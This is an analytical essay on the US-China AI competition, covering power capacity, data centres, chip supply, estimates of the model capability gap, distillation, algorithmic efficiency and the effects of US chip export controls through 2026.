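China has a clear advantage in electricity. *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026) puts the country's generating capacity at about 3,400 gigawatts, two and a half times the American total, and reports that China added 370 gigawatts in 2024. Much of the new power is wind and solar in the west of the country, so since 2022 the government has planned to send work that can tolerate delays, such as training, to data centres there. Meanwhile PJM, which runs the largest American power grid, fell six gigawatts short of its reliability target at its most recent capacity auction.

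Morgan Stanley expects the United States to be 47 gigawatts short of power by 2028. If a B300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the missing power would run over 23 million of them, more than three times what the top five American developers have now. A shortage on this scale could leave many American chips idle until they can be connected to power. The forecast already includes the gas turbines that companies install at their own sites, but companies could also build abroad or replace old chips with more efficient ones. Nvidia says its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation.

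Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Earlier published estimates for China had differed by a factor of 15, partly because many owners and the largest tenant don't publish accounts. The United States leads by only 2.3 to 1 in data-centre capacity, far less than in AI chips, although the figures include ordinary data centres and Chinese AI chips use more power for the same work. China therefore seems to have buildings and electricity for more chips than it can get. *Time* points out that China's ready energy supply could become critical if it gets more chips, from its own factories or from abroad.

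### Whether chips or customers are scarce

Chipmakers worldwide can't keep up with orders. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips they can produce, and even Nvidia, the largest buyer, plans to put less memory in its next flagship because memory is expensive and scarce. These shortages show that companies want more chips, but not necessarily that their customers are using the ones already installed, because cloud companies order chips years ahead based on the use they expect.

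Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates the capacity to run AI agents by combining chip sales data with measurements of how quickly different chips run them. This capacity grew so much faster than raw compute that the average unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If adoption were the main limit, this growth should have left a lot of capacity idle and reduced demand for new chips, but there was little sign of either by late 2026. However, the estimate covers chips sold, and some of them may still be waiting for a finished data centre.

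The evidence on whether Chinese companies are short of compute is mixed. They rent chips in Malaysia and pay smugglers for others, which would make little sense if they had plenty of good ones at home. DeepSeek has said repeatedly that compute is its biggest constraint. Yet the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying H200s, even after the United States approved them. This weakens McGuire's explanation that China refused the weaker H20 earlier as a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Chinese officials may be willing to accept a shortage for a few years to give Huawei customers.

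China's six leading AI companies also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. That is close to the ratio in compute, which would make sense if chips limited their sales, but also if Chinese customers paid little for AI and the companies bought chips to match. ChinaTalk's 20% utilisation rate can't separate these explanations either, since a company that serves the public needs spare chips for busy hours.

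Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecasts of high-bandwidth memory shipments to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build and how many agents those chips could run. Two years' production of chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or billions on cheaper ones. The agents could easily work more hours than all American office and professional workers do now.

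If China obtained a tenth of that compute, it could run from a few million to tens of millions of the most capable agents. Microsoft estimates that China had about 160 million working-age AI users in early 2026. Most of them would not need their own agent if they only asked a chatbot a few questions a week. If each wanted an agent working all day, China would run short of chips long before the United States did.

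## Whether more compute has produced better models

American AI developers have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, but their models seem to be only months ahead. These gaps can't be compared directly, because one is a ratio and the other is a length of time. A tenfold gap in compute may amount to less than a year's gap in models, so the short lead doesn't necessarily show that compute matters less than its advocates think.

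### Estimates of the gap

The gap between American and Chinese models looks smallest in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. As Rogelberg reported in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026. The American lead was more than 300 points in May 2023. The scores come from Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

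The percentage is misleading because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the gap from 2.7% to about 1.6% without changing how often any model wins. The difference in points is more informative. On a chess-style scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, which is about 56% for a 39-point lead and about 85% for a 300-point lead. The gap has therefore shrunk a great deal since 2023. But Abiri's figure of 1.7% for February 2025 seems to come from the same leaderboard, which would mean that the gap has since grown slightly.

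Asia Society puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. It doesn't explain how it reached these figures, though it mentions that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. Those models cost about a tenth as much as American ones, so their popularity partly reflects their price. Dan Wang estimates six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), also without giving a method. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the gap at up to nine months.

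Epoch AI has the best-documented estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on its capability index by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period has been American.

Scores can be converted into months in more than one way, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely get the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three methods. Suppose the leader releases models that score 140 in January and 150 in July, and the follower releases one that scores 145 in October. Counting from the leader's July model gives a gap of three months, which is too short, and counting from its January model gives nine, which is too long. Drawing a smooth line through the leader's scores gives six. The choice of method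 alone could therefore produce a difference as large as the one between Asia Society and Dan Wang.

The measured gap between models also depends on the type of test. Arena users mostly judge single answers, often to requests that both models can handle, and a pleasant tone may win votes. Long tasks magnify small differences because one mistake can spoil all the work that follows. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, few users would notice the difference in a single answer. On a task of 100 steps with no chance to correct errors, the first model would succeed 37% of the time and the second only 13%. Real agents can catch some of their mistakes, so the difference would usually be smaller. A country whose workers mostly ask chatbots short questions loses little by using the second model, but would lose much more if they began to hand over whole projects.

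### How long a tenfold gap in compute should last

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, puts model capabilities and benchmark difficulty on a single scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. It uses the scale to estimate that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so training a model of the same quality takes about a sixth as much compute as it did the year before.

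As an illustration, suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and both get the sixfold yearly improvement. The follower matches the leader's present level after t years, where 6^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If the follower's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, then (6 × 2.5)^t = 10 and it takes about 10 months. If the leader's compute grows at the same rate, the leader stays about 10 months ahead.

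A lead of less than a year is therefore roughly what a tenfold advantage in compute should produce. Dan Wang thinks the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. By the same calculation, that would put China nearly nine months behind, which is within Wang's own range. Epoch AI's average of seven months would correspond to a fivefold advantage. Other causes may explain the remaining few months.

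The result depends heavily on the rate at which efficiency improves.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Months to catch up if the follower's compute stays the same | Months if its compute grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 14 |
| 6 times | 15 | 10 |
| 16 times | 10 | 7.5 |
| 60 times | 7 | 5.5 |

The lowest rate comes from a paper by Ho, which covered 2012 to 2023 and counted only improvements in pretraining. The two highest come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included improvements made after pretraining. It drew a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. This method suits a question about catching up, but it may overstate progress in algorithms because developers have become better at tuning small models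 to do well on benchmarks. A small model may also have learned from the outputs of a larger one, and its training compute doesn't include the compute the larger one needed.

The assumption that improvements reach both sides equally is also doubtful. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, over the older networks it replaced grows as developers use more compute. A follower that trains smaller models would gain less from such an invention. If its efficiency improved only fourfold a year while its compute grew 2.5 times, it would reach the leader's present level in 12 months instead of ten.

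### Distillation, published methods and open models

Distillation lets a follower skip some of the work the leader had to do. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a LessWrong post, attributes the capabilities of Chinese models partly to China's own chips, talent and data, and partly to American help, such as smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments and distillation. The post focuses on distillation because its effect is plausibly large and American companies could do something about it.

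If American companies slowed down, distillation should become less useful as followers caught up, because a model can't learn much from a teacher it has nearly matched. A follower that relied on distillation could stay close behind for years and still struggle to take the lead.

Dan Wang says that distillation kept Chinese engineers close behind American labs "for a while", and Ahmed links the danger of a wider gap partly to a crackdown on distillation. If the gap grew after American companies blocked distillation and nothing else changed, that would be good evidence that distillation had kept it small. But Wang also says that China is falling further behind in compute, so a wider gap could result from either the loss of distillation or the shortfall in compute.

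Asia Society doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and American labs also distil models, including one another's. Asia Society argues that Chinese labs are easier to catch because they have to query American models on their owners' servers, whereas anyone can run an open Chinese model privately, without its developer seeing who is learning from it. These are good reasons to think that American companies also learn from their rivals, but they don't show how much worse Chinese models would be without distillation.

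Blocking one route to a restricted model may delay a rival less than expected. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a rival that could obtain a substitute by theft, distillation, independent development or waiting for someone else's release. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of succeeding in any given month, their rates add up. For example, if three routes would each take three years on average, the first success would come after one year on average, and closing one route would lengthen that wait to 18 months. The paper doesn't fit its model of the delay to data on China, and a crackdown could affect several routes at once.

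Ideas spread among AI companies through published methods and gossip. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends the forecast in *AI 2027* that China would trail by three to six months through 2028. It says that companies learn a lot about a rival's model by talking to it, reading the papers about it, and hiring away the people who built it. This helps a follower catch up, but AI Futures Project uses it to argue that compute is decisive. If everyone soon has the same algorithms, China can't make up for a shortage of chips by inventing better algorithms.

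Open-weight models let a follower skip even more of the work, and American firms benefit too. Cursor, an American coding software company, adapted Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and said it had trained an advanced coding model of its own. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about eight points on Epoch AI's index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A company that starts from an open model can spend its compute on improving that model rather than building one from scratch.

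### Compute divided among firms and users

No American lab can use the whole country's chips. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5 to 10%. If China put most of its chips into a single national project, that project would have about 10% of the world's compute. The leading American company might have 15 to 20%, at most twice as much.

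China has not concentrated its compute so far. DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute, and Asia Society describes Chinese developers as fierce competitors who coordinate little. Because both countries divide their chips among rivals, the top five American developers lead the top five Chinese ones in compute by about as much as the United States leads China. The division of American compute could help China catch up if China concentrated its own, but it explains little of how close Chinese models are now.

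Leaders also use some of their compute to serve customers, but this narrows the gap only modestly. Anthropic's spending in 2025 implies that about 40% of its compute, by cost, went to customers. Suppose a leader with ten times the compute uses 40% for customers and the follower uses 20%. The leader then has 7.5 times as much for research and training, and the expected gap shrinks from ten months to nine. Even if the leader gave customers half of its compute and the follower gave them none, the gap would still be seven months. The share may also be smaller than 40%. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs disclose how they use their compute, and its example disclosure has 19% going to customers and 64% to research that improves capabilities.

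### How efficient DeepSeek was

DeepSeek, the standard example of a company that caught up cheaply, was first reported to have trained its model for $6 million. According to AI Futures Project, later analysis put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion. The two figures probably cover different things, since a single training run costs much less than all of a company's chips and experiments. AI Futures Project says that DeepSeek bought many of its chips just before export controls took effect. It also found that Western models released around the same time as DeepSeek's R1 probably offered better performance for their price.

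DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and matched it for roughly a tenth of the training cost. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the cost of matching a model should fall about sevenfold in that time, or 23-fold if efficiency improves sixfold a year. DeepSeek's saving is between the two, so its engineers were keeping up with a general trend. That was an achievement for a company with so few chips, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek could do without compute.

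### Algorithms or compute

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains in model capabilities have come mostly from algorithmic progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) cites Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, as saying that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations each. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, this total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A commenter there pointed out that the claim covers only "most" of the models, so the largest could have used more.

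China has more than enough compute for a training run of that size. One H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10^26 calculations would take about 32,000 H100s three months. ChinaTalk estimated China's compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so the run would need little more than 1% of the total. Many Chinese companies could therefore get enough compute for the final run, and something other than that must be keeping their models behind.

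Compute may contribute through the research that comes before the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is compatible with algorithms having produced most of the gains. A lab may need only modest compute to train its final model because it has already used a great deal on experiments to find an efficient method. An outsider who counted only the final run would credit the improvement to algorithms, even though chips had helped to find them. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its training as efficient, but the figures are somewhat awkward for its case for chip controls because they show how little compute a frontier model can need.

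OpenAI's records give the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly each predicts unseen text, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If loss follows a power law and compute grows at a steady rate, loss should fall by slightly less each year. So compute must have grown much faster than before, or OpenAI's methods must have improved, or both.

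A plausible explanation involves both research and compute. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and began to use compute that its earlier methods couldn't exploit. If this is right, the sudden fall is partly a delayed benefit of having more chips, and it may not continue at the same speed.

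Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's article that compare OpenAI models' pretraining loss with their scores on a general capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

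GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the other three, but o1 and o3 scored higher on the index because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The difference between these models partly reflects compute, because reinforcement learning needs compute for training and reasoning models need more of it for every answer.

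The break in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in capability indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. METR had reviewed the note proposing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports.

A change of method can also look like a general acceleration. A late addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, perhaps when it started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, part of the gap between two labs at any moment depends on which adopted a new method first.

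### AI as a researcher

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can get more out of a given amount of experimental compute. The benchmark has eight open-ended research tasks. A model designs experiments and interprets their results, while the same coding agent does the programming in every test, so coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert's result as the standard.

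Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half as much compute to get equally good results. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be small. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of the models' final results shows no such acceleration. Forty hours on one chip is very little compared with the experiments that frontier labs run, and good judgement may matter more or less at a larger scale.

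More efficient experiments don't necessarily make chips less valuable. If researchers in both countries had equally good AI, each chip would do 2.3 times as much useful research, and a country with ten times as many chips would still have a tenfold lead. If only the leading country had that AI, its lead would grow to 23-fold. The follower would benefit most if it got the AI first or used it more widely, which is harder for a country that is behind.

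Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its more productive researchers more compute as well, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

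The same formula gives a rough estimate of how far talent could make up for a lack of chips. If China had a tenth of the United States' compute but four times its research labour, it would progress about 76% as fast. With twice the labour, it would progress about half as fast. AI Futures Project is less hopeful for China. In its model of AI research, even a thousandfold increase in talent speeds up progress only 25 times, so the group thinks an advantage of two to four times would hardly matter. The result doesn't quite support such a strong conclusion, because four times the talent would almost double the pace if the relationship were the same at smaller scales.

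### Why the comparison can't isolate compute

American and Chinese developers differ in much more than their chips. According to Rogelberg, private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure. That money also pays for data and researchers. Dan Wang says that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly to work with more compute, so some of the talent gap is an effect of compute. Comparing only labs with equally good researchers would therefore leave out part of the effect of compute on models. Better models also lead to more compute, because a company that has them earns more revenue and can buy more chips.

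Distillation makes the comparison even harder to interpret, because American compute can improve Chinese models. Suppose American companies doubled their compute and trained better models, and Chinese labs distilled those models six months later. Both countries' models would improve but the gap would still be six months, so the gap alone wouldn't show what the extra compute had achieved.

Experiments within a single lab avoid most of these problems, and the scaling laws from them show that a fixed method reliably produces better models when given more compute. The effect of a national lead in compute is much less certain, because rivals copy each other's methods and no one can observe how the past few years would have gone if chips had been divided differently among countries.

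Better general models may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that governments have come to treat training compute as a measure of danger because it is easy to count. Ukraine's armed forces use AI models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on chips with roughly a fourteenth the power of Nvidia's H200. A Chinese data set trains software to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships, another narrow job that doesn't need a frontier model.

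Gupta and Reddie also point out that Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on chips that complied with export rules. So the rules didn't stop China from building good models, but a large number of legal chips still provides a lot of compute. The military examples are better evidence that a country can do some important things with very little compute. They are weaker evidence about automating a wide range of office work across an economy, because a model trained to find radar equipment can't draft a contract.

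## Export controls as a test of the hardware lead

Comparing American and Chinese models can't show how much compute matters, because the two countries differ in many other ways. An experiment that limited some developers' chips and changed nothing else would be more informative. The controls that the United States has placed on chip sales to China since 2022 are the closest thing to such an experiment.

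### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. In October 2022 it restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the limit on connection speed with new performance limits that the H800 exceeded, so Nvidia designed the much slower H20. BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

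In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, capped sales to most countries and controlled the parameters of certain AI models. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

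In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation. Under a rule published in January 2026, BIS would review such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. China could buy at most half as many of the chips as American customers, and the US government would take up to 25% of the revenue, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) adds that Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

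On 16 November 2026, BIS tightened the controls again with a rule about the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. The rule took effect three days later.

### Why the new rule covers use as well as ownership

A ban on selling chips to China does little to stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Malaysia. ChinaTalk and Pilz and Khan both estimate that Chinese companies rent about a third of their compute abroad. Chinese companies can also buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that these purchases need a licence wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether a gap in the rules had existed for the previous 18 months. The November rule is meant to bring the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments, according to its announcement,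 Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there are likely to end up serving China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

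Under a separate requirement that applies worldwide, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" compute at 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or 200 of its B300s. A developer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 calculations.

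Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers across several linked sites. The rule also covers later changes in use, so an operator can't wait until the chips arrive and then rent them to Chinese companies.

Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The main penalty therefore seems to be the loss of future chips. An operator could keep serving Chinese customers with the chips it has, but its data centre would soon be out of date.

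Online retailers and social media companies can get an exemption for recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show. This could become a large gap in the rule, because ByteDance runs some of the world's biggest recommender systems and is also a leading AI developer, and many of the same chips can do both jobs. The exemption has reporting conditions, but checking what a customer runs on rented chips is harder than counting the chips. The rule also works through export licences, so it probably does little about chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

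The November rule moves from controlling chips to controlling access to chips, but it doesn't cover access to models. It removes the export classification that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model parameters. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, but that was the company's own decision. A Chinese company can still download an open-weight model, though the rule affects how much hardware it can rent abroad to run the model.

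### How many H200s reached China

The US government approved far more chips than Chinese companies received. From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Companies had applied to ship more than 3.4 million, which exceeds the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies could use in total. But applying takes little effort, and several sellers may have hoped to supply the same customer.

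The Bureau of Industry and Security's records of approved chip sales to China are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that the number of H200s shipped was "trivial". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August, although the United States had cleared each to buy up to 100,000.

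Nvidia's accounts allow a rough estimate of the total. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending on 25 October, and has since stopped shipping them. An H200 cost $40,000 to $55,000 in 2025, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy about 44,000 to 60,000 chips. If Nvidia charged Chinese customers half as much, the same sum would buy roughly 90,000 to 120,000.

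Fifty thousand H200s would add less than 2% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute, since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. All 879,000 approved chips would have added almost a third.

For much of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the American one to keep Nvidia's H200 chips out of China. Every purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In July officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). They also wanted companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would have more customers at home. Looking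 for a surge in Chinese AI after the United States loosened its controls would therefore have revealed little about whether the controls worked.

### What the controls are worth in compute

IFP compared the compute that American and Chinese companies would acquire in 2026 under nine scenarios. It was responding to reports that Trump might allow sales of the B30A, the Blackwell chip designed for China. IFP expected the B30A to be half as fast as a B300 and cost about half as much. A Chinese company could then match a cluster of B300s for only about 20% more.

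The model assumes that American companies produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and Chinese companies produce 167,000. American customers get three-quarters of the American chips that don't go to China, and allied countries get the rest. With no exports or smuggling to China, the United States acquires 5.17 million, 31 times as many as China. The other results depend partly on whether chipmakers can expand production to meet Chinese demand or must divert chips from other customers.

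| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage if production can expand | US advantage if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 times | 31 times |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4% of American chips | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| All American chip companies sell to China on a large scale | 1.6 times | 0.9 times |

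IFP chose 26% because China provided that share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% figure represents a rush to stockpile, like China's purchases of chipmaking equipment in 2024.

The 31-fold advantage is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions because it comes from dividing by a very small number. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's output is about twice what IFP assumed. Doubling Chinese production in the model cuts the advantage from 31 to about 15, but the ratio with modest B30A sales falls only from 4.0 to 3.5. The model also leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP favours strict controls, but its arithmetic is easy to check and repeat with other assumptions.

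The United States never approved the B30A, but the same model can be applied to the H200. IFP treats a B300 as equal to about 3.8 H100s, so the 879,000 approved H200s would equal about 232,000 B300s. Added to the smuggled chips, they would have cut the American advantage from 11.7 times to 7.7 times. Fifty thousand H200s would cut it only to about 11.3 times. Trump's decision to license H200s could have changed the balance of compute substantially, but so far it has hardly changed it.

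### Smuggling and renting

Export controls can keep out most of the chips that Chinese companies would otherwise buy even if some are smuggled in, though critics argue that smuggling makes the controls pointless. IFP based its figure of 4% on an estimate that 140,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024. In its model, smuggling on that scale removes more than 60% of the American advantage, which is a serious failure of enforcement. But even in the modest case, legal B30A sales would give China four times as much compute as smuggling does.

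The largest known leak was of processor dies from TSMC. IFP reports that Huawei had illicitly obtained 2.9 million of them by the end of 2024, enough to make chips equivalent to 290,000 B300s. The chips smuggled in 2024 were equivalent to about 37,000 B300s. BIS now requires chip factories to check more carefully who is behind an order, and the November rule makes it harder for them to accept designs from companies that BIS has not approved.

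Enforcement can be slow even when officials have identified a suspect. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia partner, in 2024 over the possible diversion of chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In November 2026, American officials still disagreed about whether to put the company on a trade blacklist. Megaspeed says it complies with all relevant laws.

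Renting has given Chinese companies more compute than smuggling has, and much of the renting was legal. Supporters of the controls used to reply that the United States could cut off these customers whenever it wanted, as Grunewald told Manheim, and it is now trying to do so. If Chinese companies lost all the compute they rent abroad, the American advantage would rise from about 8:1 to about 12:1, by Pilz and Khan's figures. The exemptions make a change that large unlikely, and BIS could also grant many licences.

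### Chinese chipmaking and lost sales

Controls might also speed up Chinese chipmaking by leaving Huawei with customers who can't buy elsewhere. IFP replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to replace American ones, and that Beijing will reserve customers for Huawei whatever the United States sells. Beijing could, for example, ban American chips from critical infrastructure.

The H200 sales support the second reply. The United States offered hundreds of thousands of good chips, and Beijing kept most of them out to protect Chinese chipmakers. IFP had also expected such restrictions to be short-lived or limited because Chinese factories couldn't meet demand. That was only partly right, since Beijing relaxed its limits in July but didn't remove them. The episode also can't show what China would have done if the United States had never restricted chips. By 2026 Chinese officials had good reason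 to distrust American suppliers, so the original controls may have created the determination that later made Trump's offer unattractive.

The first reply depends on controlling chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Reports cited by IFP suggest that only 5–20% of Huawei's Ascend chips worked when they left the factory, compared with perhaps 60–80% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Moolenaar* (2025), a press release from the House Select Committee on China, which supports strict controls, credits the controls for China's weakness in chipmaking. The controls probably contributed, but China was already far behind before 2022, and SMEE had been trying to build competitive lithography machines for two decades.

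China can still buy some older immersion lithography machines, which print patterns through a layer of water and can make fairly advanced chips. IFP wants to ban these sales too. ASML sold its first commercial immersion machine in 2003, and TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips with later versions in 2018. Chinese companies are testing a prototype for the much older 28-nanometre process. If they took as long as ASML did, they would have machines suitable for 7-nanometre chips around 2040, although followers can often move faster than pioneers.

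The last objection is that the controls cost American companies sales. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He told investors that Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95% to zero. Beijing's own restrictions caused part of that fall. Nvidia still earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Licensed sales to China were only about 2% of that.

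The lost sales matter more when chips are plentiful. A ban on sales to China costs Nvidia little while customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, because it can sell them the same production capacity. When chipmakers have spare capacity, the ban costs them revenue and American customers gain no extra chips. Slow adoption makes spare capacity more likely, so it also strengthens Huang's argument. Even in the tight market of August 2026, Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware.

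### Early and late effects

Export controls affect sales much sooner than they affect an economy. The table combines Grunewald's estimates with the deadlines in the November rule and the history of lithography.

| Expected effect | When it should appear |
|---|---|
| Fewer legal chip sales | Within months |
| Less rented compute | From February 2027, if BIS enforces the rule |
| Weaker Chinese models | One to two years after controls on chips |
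| Fewer or worse Chinese-made chips | Four to five years after controls on equipment |
| Chinese replacements for foreign lithography machines | Perhaps ten years or more |
| Firms and hospitals short of compute | When they want more AI than China's chips can run |

If adoption is slow, the last effect may take longest to appear. In the earlier illustration of slow adoption under export controls, the follower ran short of compute only in year eleven, and the actual controls are four years old. If Chinese hospitals and factories seem unharmed in 2026, chips may not matter much to them, or they may not yet have found enough uses for AI to run short of chips. The drawbacks of the controls may take just as long to appear, because a Chinese chip industry strengthened by them might not win many foreign customers until the 2030s.

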